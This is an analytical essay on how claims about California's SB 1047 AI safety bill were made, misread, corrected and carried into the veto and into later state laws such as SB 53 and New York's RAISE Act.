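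On 19 August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted a critic who objected that the bill covered models of "similar performance" and required developers to be able to shut down all derivatives. The passage matches the AI Alliance's statement from the spring. Both objections described a much earlier version of the bill and no longer applied when the article appeared.

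The sponsors' FAQ has no date, but its wording shows they updated only parts of it. According to the highlights at the top, a model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test, which was true only from 5 June. Further down, one answer still includes "other models with similar capabilities", a test the legislature deleted that same day, so someone reading the page in July would have found two incompatible definitions of a covered model. The Department of Technology lost its role on 20 June, and the pricing rules described in the FAQ disappeared from the bill in August.

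Anyone who suspected a problem like this could trace a phrase to its version using the dated lists of drafts on LegiScan and BillSponsor. This was slow, but readers didn't have to do it when an explainer named the version it used.

Copying text from an amended bill also caused errors. Official versions strike through deleted words, but the line can disappear when someone copies the text. In his August guide, Mowshowitz warned that he had tried to remove such words by hand and might have missed some. He missed one in the shutdown definition, which he quotes as "any all of the following". The amended bill had replaced "any" with "all", which was one of the changes that mattered in that clause.

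### Definitions, cases and predictions

A writer can also quote the right draft but misunderstand it by reading a definition without the clauses that use it. Howard did this when he concluded that a raw model, trained only to predict missing words, might not count as an "artificial intelligence model". But several of the bill's duties applied before a developer started training a covered model, and Howard wrote that training the raw model generally takes more than 99% of the computing time. Those duties would have made little sense if a raw model could never be a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar mistake when it read the definition of a derivative without checking who had duties towards derivatives.

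A concrete case can expose such mistakes, but only if the writer applies the bill's wording at each step. The Chamber of Progress quoted a case from Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. An attacker who writes poor English asks a model for a professional-sounding email, uses it to steal passwords, and breaks into a wastewater plant with his own malicious code. Ball warned that the model's developer might be investigated for perjury.

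The case is realistic, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An attacker can get help with English in many other ways, so writing the email would hardly have counted as a hazardous capability under the 5 June text. The email also couldn't make the developer's sworn statements false unless the developer had sworn to something about such attacks. Ball may have meant only that an investigation was possible, but the case is no reason to expect one.

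The shutdown case in the sponsors' walkthrough is shorter and works better. The shutdown duty applies only to models a developer controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run their own copies, which the developer doesn't control, so the duty doesn't cover those copies. A reader who disagrees can check what the bill means by "control".

Alexander was more careful with his predictions than with the shutdown clause. He offered to bet that if the bill became law, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would not stop publishing weights in the near term, and companies would not report spending a large percentage of their budgets on compliance. Offering bets made it obvious that he was predicting rather than describing the bill. The bets can't be settled because the bill was vetoed.

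In his August guide, Mowshowitz wrote that the Government Operations Agency could raise the compute thresholds "but it cannot lower them". The bill's text didn't prohibit lowering them. He was assuming that cheaper computing would by then have made the cost test harder to meet than the compute test, so lowering the compute threshold would have no effect. A reader could easily have mistaken that forecast for a rule in the bill.

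Mowshowitz was otherwise good at telling readers what his guide left out. He began with a short version that he called "a bit lossy", followed it with a list of omissions, and then quoted the bill at length. For example, the short version describes a covered model by its cost alone, and the list of omissions adds the compute test.

### Updates and corrections

Mowshowitz also became more careful about claiming that the bill's original wording supported his reading of the shutdown clause, though he did not change his mind about what the bill should do. In May, he had rejected the claim that the clause covered every copy, saying "that's not what the law says". After the legislature changed the wording on 5 June, he wrote that he had believed the narrower duty to be the bill's "previous intent". On reasonable assurance, he wrote that his interpretation definitely applied now, "whether or not"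 it had been true before.

Mowshowitz was less cautious about the new text, writing that the exception for open weights was now "impossible to miss" and that any remaining objection was "Obvious Nonsense". But the exception was worded as a double negative about discretionary licences. MultiState quoted part of it in a note on the June amendments but left out the condition about separate negotiation. It was also still unclear whether Meta had any duty towards copies on other companies' large clouds.

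Howard made the clearest correction. After the privacy committee told him what the drafters meant by their definition, he added a note at the top of his 17 June article that attributed the problems he had found to an error in that definition. He linked to a separate explanation and left the original article below the note.

In the note, Howard made a real concession. He accepted that a drafting error explained the wide gap his article had described between the bill's effect and what Wiener seemed to want. But he didn't mark the affected paragraphs, and the body still contains the claim that the bill would cover hardly any large models. He also didn't mention that the committee's rewrite, printed on 20 June, three days after he published his objection, changed the wording behind it from "artificial intelligence model" to "artificial intelligence".

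Brookings added an editor's note recording the veto but didn't correct its mistaken account of when the Attorney General could sue. The sponsors changed the highlights of their FAQ without marking the change or revising the answers underneath. The highlights then contradicted the answers, and readers couldn't tell from the page which definition was current.

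## How the claims travelled and which corrections took hold

Claims that SB 1047 would send programmers to jail or end open-weight AI could reach people who had never read an explainer about the bill. Wiener tried to answer such claims from early on. In a letter on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) complained about "inaccurate, and at times inflammatory" posts on social media and invited critics to help him improve the bill. He kept correcting claims and making concessions for three months, so when an opponent dropped a claim, it is often hard to tell whether a correction or a concession was the reason.

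### The jail claim

Critics raised fears about perjury before Y Combinator's letter. By May the Alliance for the Future was warning that the new state agency could jail developers. On 7 June Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, made a more careful objection in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). He accepted the threat of perjury for statements about the past, but doubted that a judge and jury ten years later would see a developer's forecast the way the developer had.

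Y Combinator's letter became public on 21 June in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). More than 140 startup founders had signed it, and Y Combinator's head of public policy said it had come together in less than 48 hours. The letter said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Politico summarised the argument more broadly, writing that "any misuse of their software could send them to jail", and added that people had already "parroted" the argument across the internet.

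Wiener's first denial, in the same article, was also too broad. He told Politico that this was "not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison", although an officer who knowingly lied in a certification could have been imprisoned. Wiener (2024) was more exact in his letter of 1 July, which said that only people who intentionally lie to the government would face criminal liability.

The denial didn't always accompany the claim. On 24 June Silicon Republic quoted Y Combinator's sentence in full without a reply from Wiener, and changed Politico's 140 founders to roughly 140 start-ups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, written after the 1 July letter, printed the claim and the answer together. In mid-July, Goldman's Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) correctly reported that developers would certify compliance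 under penalty of perjury, and left out the claim about failing to anticipate misuse.

The Chamber of Progress rejected the denial. On its undated page, it wrote that the text was clear "despite complaints from Sen. Wiener", and quoted the words "under penalty of perjury" and the maximum sentence of four years. These quotations prove that the penalty existed, but they don't support Y Combinator's claim, which was about honest mistakes.

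In August the legislature removed the perjury penalty. Brookings wrote that legislators had changed the bill to accommodate opposition generated in part by the misconceptions. That is a plausible explanation for this change, but the best-documented request to remove the penalty came from Anthropic, in its July letter to Buffy Wicks, and Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Y Combinator's letter may have convinced legislators that the penalty was not worth defending, but nobody involved is on record as saying so.

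### From the AI Alliance to Nancy Pelosi

The claim about open-weight models had a better basis at first, because the AI Alliance's reading of the shutdown clause was a fair one in the spring. Others were already making stronger claims. From the New World's *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 support update*, written shortly before 10 July, recalls the newsletter's warning two months earlier that the bill would "intentionally destroy" the startup and open-source ecosystems.

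Bloomberg Law's article of 7 June summarised the AI Alliance's statement and quoted Fei-Fei Li, who called the bill "troubling". It also reported Wiener's promise that the shutdown requirement would not apply to open models. Legislators had already amended the clause two days earlier.

Andreessen Horowitz took up the subject on 19 June with a question-and-answer page on its site, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, in which Midha (2024) wrote that the bill would make developers liable for "the downstream use or modification of their models". About a week before Wiener's July letter, the firm published an open letter predicting that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", as Goldman reported. It also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives.

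Other opponents also copied wording. On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) wrote to Wicks that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". Apart from an added opening clause, that sentence in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) is the same as one in the June coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics published. A legislator who received both letters therefore did not have independent readings of the bill from two opponents.

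The claim then reached Congress, or seemed to, in about two weeks:

- 6 August: Li's essay appeared in Fortune, with the argument that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI.
- 7 August: Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener.
- 15 August: Lofgren and seven other Democrats wrote to Newsom.
- Within the next six days: Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition.
- 21 August: OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill.

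In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the claims began with Andreessen Horowitz and spread through "more reputable people". He wrote that Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and that OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members. He also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company and that her essay didn't disclose this.

This account is strongest on the citations and weaker on how the chain of claims began. The AI Alliance had objected to the shutdown clause in the spring, and Li was criticising the bill by early June, so she may not have got her view from an investor. She should still have disclosed the investment.

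The shutdown claim itself also probably didn't travel the whole chain. In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren warned that companies might "simply not release models in California", citing Meta's decision to withhold advanced models from Europe. That forecast doesn't depend on how one reads the shutdown clause. Lovely's example of an error in the 15 August letter concerns federal testing guidance, not open models. He quotes only Pelosi's judgement that the bill was "ill informed", and he found few arguments in OpenAI's letter. On this evidence, Pelosi and OpenAI received mainly a list of respected opponents.

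The letter of 15 August suggested that the bill would slow open-source innovation. The bill's supporters could reasonably have called this forecast unlikely, but in *Setting the Record Straight* they replied that "this is inaccurate", as if it were a misreading of the bill.

### Corrections that grew in the retelling

Others repeated Wiener's correction about shutdown with more certainty than he had expressed. On 1 July he wrote that "we believe" the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives no longer in their possession. Lovely quoted the sentence without "we believe", presenting an opinion about an ambiguous text as fact. In September Brookings went further and wrongly claimed that earlier versions had been unambiguous.

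Lovely also wrote that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance, but the exemption had a stricter standard until 5 June.

One of Wiener's own errors spread the same way. He had written that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Goldman quoted this two weeks later without mentioning that the bill allowed the state to act before any harm occurred.

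### What the pollsters asked

Both sides also cited public opinion. Most voters probably didn't know the bill's text, so pollsters had to describe it, and their descriptions largely determined the answers.

| Who ran or commissioned the poll | Key words of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | "small startup companies"; "tens of millions of dollars in fines"; "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
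| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, late August | "conduct safety tests"; liability for "catastrophic harm" without "appropriate precautions" | About 70% support |
| Center for AI Safety, by June | "test for safety risks"; "creating biological weapons"; "reasonable safeguards" | 77% support |
| Economic Security Project, after the bill passed | Nearly the same as the Center for AI Safety's | 78% support |

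CalChamber's question was the least accurate. The bill allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, but only for a company that had spent over $100 million on computing for one model, which a small startup is unlikely to have done. Respondents also heard that "burdensome regulations" like SB 1047 might drive companies and jobs out of California, but heard nothing about the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

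Supporters' poll questions were closer to the bill's text but just as one-sided. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored the bill, had its pollster describe weapons and power cuts, then "reasonable safeguards" against them. The question didn't mention audits, costs or open-weight models, so respondents had little apparent reason to say no.

The Economic Security Project used almost the same description in a poll after the bill had passed. By then legislators had removed the exemption, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and weakened the standard of care, yet support differed by only one point. The polls surveyed different groups (likely California voters in one, registered voters nationwide in the other), so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that respondents approved of the idea of safety tests rather than any particular version of SB 1047. Politico and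 Transformer nevertheless reported the 77% as support for the bill.

Polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for the bill rose from about 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% at the end of the month. The rise from July to late August exceeds the margins of error, but it would show a change of opinion only if the polls had all asked the same question.

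### Persuaded, or overtaken by an amendment

The table gives the first notable use of each claim, which isn't necessarily the first use. The last four rows include two claims by Wiener and one that its author corrected.

| Claim | Under the text of that date | Correction | Amendment that followed | Did the claimant change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to foresee misuse could mean jail (Y Combinator, 21 June) | Misreading | Wiener, 1 July | August: perjury penalty removed | No known retraction |
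| Developers must be able to shut down strangers' copies (AI Alliance, spring) | Defensible | Wiener, 1 July | 5 June, 20 June and August: duty narrowed | Not known |
| Developers must guarantee safety (coalition letter, June) | Misreading | Brookings, 27 September | August: "reasonable care" | Not known; NetChoice's joint letter repeated the idea in late August |
| The bill could cover "pedestrian software" (Y Combinator, 21 June) | Misreading | Wiener, 1 July | None needed | No known retraction |
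| Companies must follow federal guidance that doesn't exist (Lofgren, 7 August) | Mostly wrong | Wiener, 11 August | August: developers "shall consider" guidance | Repeated on 15 August, milder by 19 August |
| A raw model isn't an "artificial intelligence model" (Howard, 17 June) | Weak reading | Privacy committee, to Howard | 20 June: term reworded | Yes, in a note |
| The state can sue only after a catastrophe (Wiener, 1 July) | Misreading | Anthropic's July letter, indirectly | August: most penalties require harm or an imminent threat | No known correction |
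| The exemption for downloaded copies is "crystal clear" (Wiener, 1 July) | Overstated | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | August: missing words added | No known correction |

Howard is the only person who was clearly persuaded, and he accepted the drafters' explanation in a published note. His claim was probably easier to give up because it was technical and no campaign depended on it.

The August amendment ended the dispute over the jail claim by removing the perjury penalty, so it no longer mattered whether Y Combinator had understood perjury. When NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September, it cited compliance costs, liability and investors leaving, and mentioned neither jail nor open models. This omission would be equally expected whether NVCA had been convinced by the corrections or had only read the amended bill.

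Lofgren's claim about guidance is the best test of whether a correction took hold, because Wiener answered it before the bill was amended. Wiener (2024) told her on 11 August that several of her claims were factually inaccurate and that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. Four days later she signed the letter to Newsom, which repeated the claim about guidance almost unchanged. She and Eshoo credited the bill with more flexibility only on 19 August, after the amended text was published, and then turned to the narrower complaint that the standards were immature.

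Wiener misdescribed the bill on shutdown and on lawsuits, and the legislature later amended it on both points to bring it closer to what he had said. The final text matched his description of shutdown almost completely, but it still didn't match his description of lawsuits, because the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

### What the veto message used

Newsom's main argument in his message of 29 September was about the size of the models covered. He also repeated, in a mild form, the forecast that the bill might curtail innovation. He didn't mention perjury, shutdown or open-weight models, and he didn't claim that developers had to guarantee safety.

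The contested claim Newsom used most in his veto message was that the science wasn't ready. In the passages that the privacy committee later reprinted, he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" and pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. Lofgren and her colleagues had made much the same argument to him in August, but the message doesn't cite them, so their influence is only an inference.

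He also disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve", and he answered those who wanted to leave the matter to Washington by writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Newsom's veto message doesn't show whether the campaign mattered. Legislators had already fixed the clauses behind the jail and shutdown claims, so he had no reason to mention those claims even if they had helped to turn people against the bill. A governor may also leave some of his reasons out of a veto message. According to Lovely, Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

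### What later laws kept

Newsom appointed Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, to co-lead the group that advised him on a replacement. SB 1047's successor, SB 53, "seeks to implement" the recommendations in the group's report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Large developers publish a framework and must follow it |
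| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, if their job concerns safety risks; not contractors |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Dangerous models | Release prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
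| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The committee gave reasons for some of these changes. An earlier draft of SB 53 had required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The legislature dropped the audits, cut the fines and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules "to address opposition concerns". Those concerns were about SB 53 in 2025. The same trade associations had opposed SB 1047, but the committee didn't attribute the changes to that earlier opposition.

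The whistleblower rules have the clearest history. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, joined more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google in asking for better protection. They argued that existing law protects people who report crimes, but many dangers of AI aren't yet illegal. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that the privacy committee recommended wider protection in SB 1047 soon afterwards. Newsom's advisers made the same argument in 2025, and the committee quoted it as a reason for the rules in SB 53.

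SB 53 kept incident reporting in a much weaker form. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if no one had yet been hurt. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. SB 53 also allows 15 days for reporting, the limit Anthropic had requested without success in July 2024, though the committee didn't mention that request.

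SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and "made in good faith". The exemption protects an officer whose honest forecast turns out wrong, and Y Combinator had said such a person would go to jail. It closely matches that objection, but the committee listed it only among the changes made for opponents in general.

The committee gave no specific reason for leaving the shutdown duty or the release prohibition out of SB 53. It described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and focused on transparency, which explains both omissions only in general terms. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but shutdown isn't among the ten topics that the September analysis lists for the published framework.

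CalChamber's position on small companies had reversed. In 2024 it warned in a poll question that SB 1047 would fine small startups. In 2025 it and two other trade associations complained that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers, since "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models". They called this consistent with their position on SB 1047. They also asked for a clause freeing developers from responsibility for models that third parties had substantially modified, an issue still unresolved from the 2024 dispute.

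New York's RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, stayed closer to SB 1047. It required a safety framework, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 72 hours. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the smallest compute cost at which SB 1047 would have applied, which suggests that the figures were borrowed from that bill. The committee compared the act with SB 53 but didn't discuss where the figures came from.

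Illinois followed with SB 315. When legislators from the three states jointly called on AI companies to agree on a pace for development, the California State Senate credited them with writing the country's first AI safety laws, "beginning with" SB 53. SB 1047 isn't among those laws because it was never enacted, and any influence it had on the Illinois act is a matter of inference.
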